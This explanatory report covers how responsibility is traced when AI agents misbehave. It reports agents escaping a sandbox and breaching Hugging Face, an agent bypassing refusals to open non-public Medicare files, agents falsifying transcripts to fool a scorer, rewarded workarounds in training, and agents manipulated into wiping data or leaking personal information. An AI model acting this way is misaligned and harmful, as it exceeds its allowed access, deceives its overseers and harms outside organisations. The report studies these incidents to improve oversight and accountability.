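Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff determined on 27 June that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI writes only that they "advised" this, and doesn't identify anyone with the authority to overrule them. It is therefore unclear whether someone more senior considered the advice or the evaluation continued because nobody ordered a halt.

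By then, the responders had connected the suspicious activity with the message board. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. Colleagues had known about the board for at least nine days. As at Société Générale, different people each had some of the evidence, and nobody put it together.

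Gaps in the leaders' knowledge affected the repair. Responders treated the events of early July as a server compromise and fixed the server, but the agents still tended to look for ways to communicate and soon found a new one. METR reports that OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, but neither report says who approved it or what that person knew.

Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by shutting the agents out. OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were involved, and it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a possible victim itself. On 20 July, it asked for help revoking Hugging Face credentials that it had found while investigating the 19 July alert. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because the attackers had used them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

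The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm that day. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool. But if they had got the credentials earlier and disabled the tool, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its own role.

### Why supervision failed

OpenAI describes the incident as the result of a rare combination of events, including impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that led agents away from their goals. All of these clearly contributed, but not all were rare. OpenAI itself reports that in early May, agents responded to accidentally impossible tasks by trying to get round their limits and leaving messages for one another.

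The evidence that impossible tasks prompted the search for other agents is good. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. Task for task, an unsolved one was about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that some model had solved:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents that were allowed to reason more were also more likely to join the board. But a broken task doesn't explain why an agent would attack another company instead of reporting the problem. Principals often ask for things that turn out to be impossible, and a safe agent has to be able to fail at them.

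Training may explain why these agents wouldn't give up. OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that it had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, although the site had no setting for this. The agent bypassed the site's controls to change the time and was also rewarded.

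This kind of probing became more common during one of the persistent model's training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, increased sharply. OpenAI thinks the agents had learned from exercises with an official collaboration tool that working together helped, and then worked together even where they had no such tool.

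These findings are plausible, but they don't prove that the rewards caused the attack, because OpenAI reports no comparison with a similar model trained without them. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that the tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold in some cases when it used the standing instructions and software from its commercial products. Training may therefore have made the behaviour possible, while the bare test environment did little to discourage it.

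Weak isolation allowed these tendencies to cause harm. The agents had no direct route to the internet, but the package server did, and they used flaws in it to get out. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face regardless of the agents' tendencies. Depending on isolation alone is still risky, because days after OpenAI had fixed some flaws, the agents escaped again through one nobody had known about.

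For supervisors, the most important cause seems to be the failure to pass warnings upward, because it left the other causes in place. If the team that saw the message board in May had persuaded OpenAI to shut it down, the persistent model would not have trained with access to it, and the July agents might have been less inclined to look for one another.

Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have been enough on its own. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations in early July, but cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July with the underlying behaviour unchanged. A pause gives people time to investigate, but it helps only if whoever approves the restart learns what the investigators found.

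OpenAI could also have looked for this behavior by checking complete runs at random, without waiting for an alarm. If 6% of the agents used the board, a sample of 50 runs would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.94^50). If OpenAI launched 50,000 agents, the share would be 2.4% and the chance about 70%. Software would have had to do most of the reading, because many of these records run to millions of words or word fragments. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read agents' reasoning, but mainly for its internal coding agents and not for research tests like this one.

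OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim may be true, but it concerns a failure OpenAI had already studied, as did the company's earlier replay of past misconduct. An earlier alert also helps only if the people who receive it act on it, and the evaluation continued even after the tool raised the alarm on 27 June.

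### How independent the investigation was

METR's account is the best outside evidence of what the agents did, but it can't confirm what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents and to events between 26 June and 13 July. Nearly all the records METR read began on 7 July or later. METR could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response, how training had produced the behaviour, or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, though the company had little reason to invent facts that embarrassed it.

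Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began with about 80 records of agents' work and asked for more. OpenAI eventually provided about 1,300, which METR estimates cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Agents had altered parts of some of these records. METR could not run its own tests on the persistent model because OpenAI had blocked all access to it, even for its own researchers.

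Three people could not read nearly all of the material, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR estimates that the computing would have cost about $400,000 at normal prices. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR could not rule out that the model had lied to it. A model used to investigate agents can share their faults, just as a model used to monitor them can.

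OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It used this power to limit direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and to cut details it considered commercially sensitive. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Critics objected that a company under investigation shouldn't have such control, and that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents.

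METR accepted free computing credits but no payment. It acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The report is still damaging to OpenAI in many places, so the company evidently didn't remove everything unwelcome. The scope restrictions probably mattered more than the redactions, because METR could describe a cut it disagreed with but couldn't investigate a subject it had agreed to exclude.

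The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Those records would make it easier for outsiders to check METR's findings about the agents. To find out who received the warnings in May and June, and whom they told, investigators would also need OpenAI's internal messages and the power to question its staff.

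## How is a departure traced through a chain of agents and people?

A company's AI agent reads some customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email revealed something it shouldn't have. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Auditable Agents* to argue that most companies running agents today could not confidently explain what went wrong.

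An investigator has to establish which component sent the email, under whose authority it acted, and whose different choice would have prevented the leak. A sub-agent may have sent the email on the employee's authority, while the person best placed to prevent the leak was an administrator who had connected the agent to the whole customer database. Good records can identify the component and largely establish the authority, but they can't determine whose choice would have prevented the leak, because that depends on what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

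### Audit trails

An audit trail is a record that lets someone reconstruct events later. For an agent, it should cover tool calls, file changes, approvals and every handover of a task, with the details of each. If the log shows that the agent queried the customer database but omits the query and the results, an investigator won't know what the agent saw.

Earlier attempts matter too. For example, a policy check may have blocked the agent's first email before an employee approved a reworded version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, nobody can tell whether the agent did its job properly or bypassed the block.

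A single field missing from a log can make a whole class of rules impossible to check. If a company requires a person to approve each outside email but its log has no field for approvals, the log can't show whether the agent complied, however many entries it has. Nian and colleagues classify such a case as undecidable, rather than compliant or in violation. The category is useful because an investigator who finds no approval in such a log might otherwise conclude that nobody gave one.

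The investigator also needs to know whether anyone has changed the log. Nian and colleagues grade its protection on four levels:

- None: someone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- Append-only: the system accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones.
- Hash-chained: each entry is tied to the one before by a short digital fingerprint, so changing an entry breaks the later links.
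- Signed: a digital signature lets outsiders verify entries without relying on the system that produced them.

Signing a log after an incident protects it only from then on, since the signature can't prove that nobody altered the log beforehand.

Strong protection doesn't have to slow an agent down much. Aegis, a program by members of the same team, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The team was testing its own tool, but the difference between the two times is large. Privacy is a harder problem, because a log complete enough to explain the leaked email would probably also contain the leaked information.

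### How much of the chain a log preserves

Aegis records which component made a call, but not the full chain of delegation that led to it. Nian and colleagues describe a typical gap. Agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses another company's add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call, but not that A set the task or that the system chose the add-on during the run.

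Two proposed measures show how well a log preserves the chain from the component that carried out an action back to the principal who started the task. They cover only actions relevant to the organisation's policies, such as payments, messages and file changes.

Attribution Completeness = actions whose full chain the log preserves ÷ all relevant actions

Attribution Chain Depth = total chain members recovered, counting back from each action without a gap ÷ all relevant actions

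If a log records ten actions and has the full chain for seven of them, Attribution Completeness is 7 ÷ 10, or 70%. If each action's full chain has four members (an add-on, a sub-agent, a main agent and an employee) and the log records only the first two for the other three actions, Attribution Chain Depth is (7 × 4 + 3 × 2) ÷ 10 = 3.4.

Depth is misleading on its own. Another log might contain ten five-member chains, each missing only the employee at the top. Its depth would be 4, which is better than 3.4, but its completeness would be 0, and the investigator couldn't connect any action with a person. Completeness can also mislead, because it counts all actions equally, and the three broken chains might be the only three payments. Both measures require knowing the true chains, so a company can calculate them in a test but not for a real incident in which the chain is in dispute.

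Another method from the team can attribute some text to the agent that wrote it, even without a log. It puts a faint statistical signal in each agent's text that an auditor with the right key can detect. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the correct agent. In a harder test, where the researchers had removed all agent identifiers, its accuracy was 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. That is far too low to justify blaming a particular agent. The method also doesn't identify who asked for the text.

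### Agent identities

A chain is useful only if each name in it refers to one identifiable thing. This is harder to ensure with software than with people, because an operator can run a thousand copies of an agent or replace the model behind it overnight. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, its investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name, usually the main coordinator's.

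A login does not reliably identify who took an action. When an agent uses a colleague's login, as some did in Lim and Neo's tests, the log records the agent's actions under the colleague's name.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose an agent identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a profile of the agent's usual behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a time-limited delegation from a human principal. The fingerprint and profile are meant to catch an operator who registers one model and secretly runs another. Existing standards for cloud software can confirm which machine or container is running, but not which model. The delegation is meant to stop an owner from disowning the agent after it does damage.

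This evidence can establish that someone used the owner's key to authorise the agent until Friday, but the owner can still argue that the damaging act was outside the agent's scope or that a thief had the key. The behaviour profile may also produce false alarms, since an agent can behave differently because its task has changed.

### Credentials that narrow at each step

To establish what an agent was allowed to do, an investigator needs the terms on which each member of the chain passed the task on. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose building those terms into the credential itself. Their "delegation capability token" is a digital pass to which each holder can add restrictions before handing it on. Cryptography prevents later holders from removing them. A chain of such tokens might look like this:

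| Holder | Files | Spending limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | All finance folders, read and edit | $5,000 | End of the month |
| Main agent | One project folder, read and edit | $500 | 6 pm today |
| Sub-agent | One file in that folder, read only | $0 | 3 pm today |

The sub-agent's permissions are whatever remains after every restriction:

Sub-agent's permissions = employee's permissions ∩ main agent's limits ∩ sub-agent's limits

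The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets, so permissions can stay the same or shrink at each step but never grow. Military officers follow the same rule when they delegate authority. If a sub-agent without edit permission tries to edit the file, the server refuses. If the sub-agent turns out to have had permission to edit every finance folder, the investigator can look for the handover where someone should have added a limit and didn't.

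Tomašev and colleagues would also restrict which permissions an agent may grant to others. An agent that can use a payment system competently may still be bad at judging which other agents should have access to it.

A token records an agent's permissions, which are easier to specify than the limits of its authority. For example, a token can let an agent read a folder, but it can't easily limit that access to answering one question from an auditor. If an attacker tricks an agent into misusing a valid token, every credential in the chain will still look correct.

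### Liability firebreaks

Even with perfect records, a user can't be expected to inspect every agent in a long chain. A personal assistant might use a travel-booking agent, which uses a payment agent, which uses a fraud checker the user has never heard of. Tomašev and colleagues worry that responsibility will disappear in such a chain.

One proposal is for contracts to set "liability firebreaks" in advance. At each firebreak, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user against its sub-agents' failures, or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Firebreaks would be stricter for actions that are hard to reverse, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database.

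Elsewhere in the chain, each agent is responsible for the one it hired. If A hires B, B hires C, and C's mistake costs A money, A claims the loss from B, and B then claims it from C. B also monitors C and sends A signed reports, so A mainly has to judge how well B supervises.

It isn't obvious what it would mean for software to accept liability. As DeBardeleben pointed out, an agent has no career or reputation to lose. It also normally owns nothing, so its promise to cover a loss is worth only as much as the money behind it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever takes on a task should first deposit money that it can lose if the work fails. If the deposit is $500 and a sub-agent's mistake costs the user $12,000, the user bears the other $11,500 unless an insurer or the company running the agent has agreed to pay.

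An agent can therefore meaningfully accept liability only if a person or organisation has agreed beforehand to honour its commitments. That agreement will have limits, and an agent that promises more than they allow has exceeded its authority. A firebreak is useful because someone must settle which person or company will pay before the work continues. It does not settle whether a court would enforce the arrangement.

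A different weakness of asking for fresh authority is that the user may approve without understanding what the agents further down the chain will do. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this could create a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for when a person takes the blame for a system they don't really control. To avoid this, the request would have to explain what the next agents will do and how much harm they could cause. The proposal is conceptual, and there is no experimental evidence that firebreaks work.

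### Whose choice made the difference

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure how much one person's choice mattered:

Degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other choices that would have to change for this person's choice to decide the outcome. If no changes to the other choices would let it decide the outcome, the person's responsibility is 0.

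They illustrate the idea with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter could have reversed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one supporter could reverse it, so k = 5 and each has a responsibility of 1/6.

The same calculation works for two reviewers who both approve an agent's harmful action:

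| Company's rule | What would have blocked the action | k | Responsibility of each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action needs both approvals | Either reviewer refusing | 0 | 1 |
| The action needs only one approval | Both reviewers refusing | 1 | 1/2 |

These figures measure how close each reviewer was to being able to prevent the harm. They are not shares of the blame, since they add up to 2 under the stricter rule. If ten reviewers approve an action that needed only one approval, each has a responsibility of 1/10, although the action is just as harmful as it would be with one approval.

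The measure also helps show where supervision can be effective. If 700 agents join an attack that any one of them could have completed alone, each has a responsibility of 1/700. An engineer who could have ended all the runs with one decision has a responsibility of 1.

The analysis so far leaves out what people knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, roughly the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given their beliefs at the time. If a reviewer could have blocked a command on her own and thought there was a 10% chance that it would delete an archive, her degree of blame for the deletion is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

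A reviewer who never reads the commands might put the chance near zero and so escape almost all blame. One remedy is to use the estimate a careful reviewer would have made instead. Courts applying the law of command responsibility similarly consider what a commander should have known.

Counting changes also treats every alternative as equally reasonable. The email would not have leaked if the company had never bought computers, but no investigator would start there. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that considers what is normal or typical, since this is known to affect what people regard as a cause. Using that definition, an investigator would focus on whoever broke an established procedure. The definition is less helpful when a company is running a new kind of agent for which nobody has established normal practice.

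### Finding the agent and step at fault

Several research groups have tried to automate part of this search by having software identify the agent at fault and the decisive error from the record of a failed multi-agent run. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest critical error that caused the failure.

The usual starting point is Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. The best accuracy in their study was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. The models tested are now old, and researchers have since trained models specially for the task, including AgenTracer, which was trained on about 2,500 failed runs with the faulty steps labelled.

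Benchmarks from 2026 have changed how researchers establish what caused a run to fail. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept only those that then failed, so the cause doesn't depend on someone's later reading of the record. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, the inserted error has a responsibility of 1, because the run had succeeded without it.

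Real failures often have several causes, and experts may disagree about which was decisive. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accounts for this with expert labels that allow for more than one perspective on a run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) scores the agent and the step separately, and also reports a score that accepts answers close to the right step. With a tolerance of two steps, an answer of step 42 would count if the error was at step 40. Scores from these benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable with the 14.2% from Who&When.

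A more serious limitation for supervisors is that all these tests use runs that failed at their task. They leave out agents that overstep while completing it, as some did in AuthorizationBench. The tests also look for a fault only among the agents' steps, so a method like this might identify the first deletion in Yue's inbox, but it would miss her decision to give the agent access it didn't need.

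### When owner, requester and developer all contributed

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe several cases in which more than one person is to blame. They gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, chat access and virtual machines with few restrictions. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents and often tried to make them misbehave. Each agent had an owner who controlled its setup, but other people could also message it.

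A researcher emailed a fictional password as a secret to Ash, an agent she did not own, and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account. After she approved this twice, Ash wiped its local email setup. Ash's owner had to reinstall the setup by hand, and the email was still in the online mailbox.

At least four parties could have acted differently:

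| Party | Contribution | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Kept pressing and approved the reset | Change the password |
| Owner | Let the agent wipe its email setup but gave it no tool to delete one email | Provide the tool and restrict the reset |
| Developers of OpenClaw | Provided no reliable way to tell the owner's authority from anyone else's | Require the owner's confirmation for destructive actions |
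| Developer of the model | Supplied a model that gave way to a persistent stranger | Train the model to consult the owner |

If any one of these alternatives would have saved the email setup, the formula gives each party a responsibility of 1. The parties can still be distinguished by what they knew or could have foreseen. The requester knew that Ash was about to reset the account, because Ash had called this the "nuclear" option and checked with her. The model's developer might have foreseen the general weakness, but not its effect on this particular mailbox.

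In another case, researchers planted a Social Security number and bank details in the mailbox of a fictional owner. The agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for the number. A researcher who had invented a project and an urgent deadline then asked for the emails themselves, and Jarvis sent them with the number included. Shapira and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the person who requested the emails or with whoever created the agent without adequate safeguards, but leave the question open. The requester seems most to blame because he lied. But his guilt doesn't excuse the people who set up the agent, because it's predictable that strangers will lie to an agent anyone can contact.

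Agents can also assign blame wrongly. Ash posted an account of the password incident on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for credential theft, although the researcher had given Ash the password and asked it to delete the email.

These cases show that such failures can happen. Shapira and colleagues weren't trying to measure how often they happen, and some of the problems came from early, unfinished software.

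### Why records can mislead

Ash had wrongly reported that the secret was gone. Transcripts recorded by a separate system are usually better evidence than an agent's own account, but agents can sometimes falsify those too. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated in the Hugging Face case (at least 96 of about 1,300) contained falsified records of commands or their results. METR found only small, obvious tests of falsification, and the agents said they aimed to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because METR's software missed several known examples and more skilful falsification would be harder to detect.

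Hash chains and signatures would not have exposed these entries, because they reveal only changes made after an entry is written, and these were false from the start. Checking the entries against an outside source, which is how staff exposed Kerviel's fraud, would be more useful here.

Records can also have unintended gaps. Most of the transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because resets had erased recent entries. They also didn't include times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that they had significantly altered the board but can't rule it out.

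METR estimated how complete its transcripts were by picking 100 messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An organisation could check its own audit trail in a similar way, by starting from known effects and trying to trace each one to its source in the log.

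The AI agents that read most of the material for METR made errors of their own. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to check thoroughly.

Some of the errors were about who had authority. In the case where an AI reader's summary obscured an agent's deception, the agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR had a second AI reader review the case, and that reader suggested the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Those agents had no authority to approve it. AI readers can help investigators find the relevant passages, but a person still needs to check who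 had the authority to approve an action.

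## How do AI companies divide responsibility for the agents they run?

Once investigators trace a departure to a company, they still have to find out who inside it was supposed to act. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, also run huge numbers of agents in training and tests. Companies usually divide the duties roughly as follows, though the details differ.

| Who | Main duty | Power over a run |
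|---|---|---|
| Team running the agent | Sets the task, tools and limits, and reads the results | Can end its own runs |
| On-call staff | Answer alarms and judge how urgent they are | Can recommend a halt, and sometimes order one |
| Security and safety leads | Set rules for isolation and monitoring, and manage incidents | Can cut off access if executives have given them that authority |
| Executives | Decide what to build and which risks to accept | Can stop anything |
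| Board | Oversees the executives | Can overrule them, usually after the event |
| Outside evaluators | Test models or review incidents | Can only report what they find |

On-call staff are in the most awkward position. An engineer on call at three in the morning may have the technical permission to end another team's expensive experiment but not be sure they have the authority. That uncertainty may have influenced OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June, when they advised that the cyber tests did not need to stop.

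### What the published frameworks settle

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for managing severe risks from their models. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a staff panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision, which the board can reverse. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can also halt a release.

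Anthropic comes closest to making a single officer responsible. In the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions, receives reports of non-compliance from staff, and tells the board about serious cases. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate.

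Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, committees such as the company's AGI Safety Council approve the response when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

These documents mostly cover what happens when a model becomes more capable or is about to be released. But OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. DeepMind extended its reviews to large internal deployments in September 2025, which covers part of the gap. None of these versions says who may halt a single test run when an alarm goes off at night. The companies may have settled this in internal documents, but outsiders can't check.

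Someone with the authority to stop a model also has to know everywhere it is running. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company shut down the research models on 23 July and stopped training and inference on 25 July, but found one last saved version still running on 29 July. That was nine days after it made the link, a long time given how fast the agents worked.

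### The three lines model

Many banks and other large companies divide responsibility for risk among three lines, a scheme that the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. The first line is the operators, who manage the risks of their own work. The second is a risk or compliance function, which sets standards and challenges the operators. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board so that managers can't suppress the findings.

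Suppose a developer bans internet access during a test. The team running the test configures the sandbox. The risk function watches for forbidden traffic and can order a halt. Months later, internal auditors pick some old alarms at random and trace who received each one, what they decided, and whether it reached anyone who could stop the run. The auditors are looking for the kind of failure that kept OpenAI's warnings from reaching the leaders who needed them.

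Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued in 2023 that frontier developers need an internal audit function. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to a second line of defense, which oversees risk management, than to internal audit. It is not very independent, since the chief executive appoints its members and decides whether to follow their advice.

Separate audit teams have limits. Auditing is slow, whereas the agents on OpenAI's message board went from a request for help to an attack within three days. Société Générale's separate checking departments accepted a trader's explanations for well over a year. An audit team would also need access to the records of runs and the technical skill to read them, which few people have.

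### An agent in a Medicare portal

A case in Australia tested OpenAI's internal arrangements in a different way. An agent departed from its approved plan and did little damage, but news of this took 12 weeks to reach the government concerned.

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model research questions like those users might ask, to be answered from published statistics. One was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

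The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent bypassed the refusals and opened non-public files. This happened on 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Canberra. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw any patient's records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, is quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* as calling the impact "relatively minor".

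The departure itself was plain. OpenAI acknowledged in OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had used government websites in ways they were not authorised to. What angered the government most was the delay:

| Interval | Length | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach (18 June) to OpenAI's internal record (by 12 August) | Up to 55 days | Nobody noticed the breach until OpenAI reviewed old runs |
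| Internal record to OpenAI's email (10 September) | 29 days | OpenAI wanted to establish the facts |
| Email to the prime minister's office (19 September) | 9 days | The email went to a public inbox, and the agency rated the incident as low in impact |
| Email to the hearing in Sydney (6 October) | 26 days | The government checked the breach and made it public before a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI |

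The first delay was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI discovered the breach only because the unrelated Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search billions of past training and evaluation runs. Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the hearing that it might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

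OpenAI chose the second delay. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon later said the company had learned it was better to send partial information early.

The email seems to have contained an error even though OpenAI waited 29 days to send it. As published in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. IT-Online reports that OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among what the agent had retrieved. Unless OpenAI used "credentials" differently in the two documents, waiting had not made the notice reliable. Services Australia repeated the email's claim in a briefing for its minister on 18 September.

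OpenAI emailed the Australian government about the breach at 2:42 am on a Thursday, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Kwon said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that staff had thought of the breach "as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. A security engineer who finds a flaw in someone's website would normally do the same, but here the company's own agent had broken into government systems, and reporting that to ministers is an executive's job.

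OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in September, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The meeting was a chance to tell Marles about the breach, which OpenAI's security team had by then known about for at least three weeks. It isn't clear whether Altman knew. If he did, he chose not to raise it at the meeting or did so only informally. If he didn't, OpenAI had no working rule for telling him that one of its agents had entered a foreign government's computers.

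The Australian side was slow for similar reasons. Services Australia's security staff opened the email during a daily inbox check on Friday afternoon. They began validating the report on Monday, confirmed the flaw on Tuesday and took the portal offline that evening. The minister's advisers heard on Thursday and the prime minister's office on Saturday. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which exists to understand this kind of behaviour, also learned of the breach on Saturday, after a member of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had told it. The "low" impact rating was reasonable for the data involved, but it didn't reflect how unusual the intruder was.

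### What Australia has decided since

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies. He kept the full report secret, apparently for national security reasons, so the public can see its recommendations but not its findings.

CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models "go rogue". But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Another recommendation is to protect companies that report incidents and near misses promptly, since a company that expects a report to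 be used against it has a reason to delay reporting by continuing to investigate.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a regulator with the power to impose large penalties, and intends to introduce legislation in 2027. Officials will consider a new offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company didn't take reasonable steps to stop it. Because the offence would apply to the company, it wouldn't by itself settle which manager had to take those steps.

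OpenAI isn't expected to face consequences for the June breach. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but there is little evidence for this. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese didn't answer directly when a journalist asked whether the conduct was legal.

Documents released to parliament on 23 November show, almost hour by hour, which Australian officials knew what. For OpenAI, the public has only a few dates and Kwon's explanations, in which he refers to what "people" thought. The public still doesn't know who decided to wait 29 days or who approved the email.

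### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic has had similar incidents. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April. The Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations. It had also paused for several weeks its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model learns from rewards. In September, Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident.

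The first of these incidents also went undisclosed for months, so slow discovery isn't unique to OpenAI. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney hearing that the company had since reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian case like OpenAI's. The result is reassuring, but outsiders don't know how much the company's own search would miss.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI made changes in containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these include more isolated sandboxes, tighter control over access to models, and much more computing power for monitoring agents' reasoning. The company also quarantined the model that drove the attack and delayed some training.

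Incident response most directly affects who decides. OpenAI says it is centralising the process, which should make it less likely that one team will know about a message board while another repairs the server behind it. The company was still reviewing its procedures for handling misbehaviour in training when it published its technical report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contains essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. Without it, readers can't tell whether staff misunderstood the danger, lacked the authority to act, or felt pressure to keep the tests running, and each would need a different remedy.

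In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. This let directors monitor the investigation, though the staff and advisers carrying it out still worked for the company.

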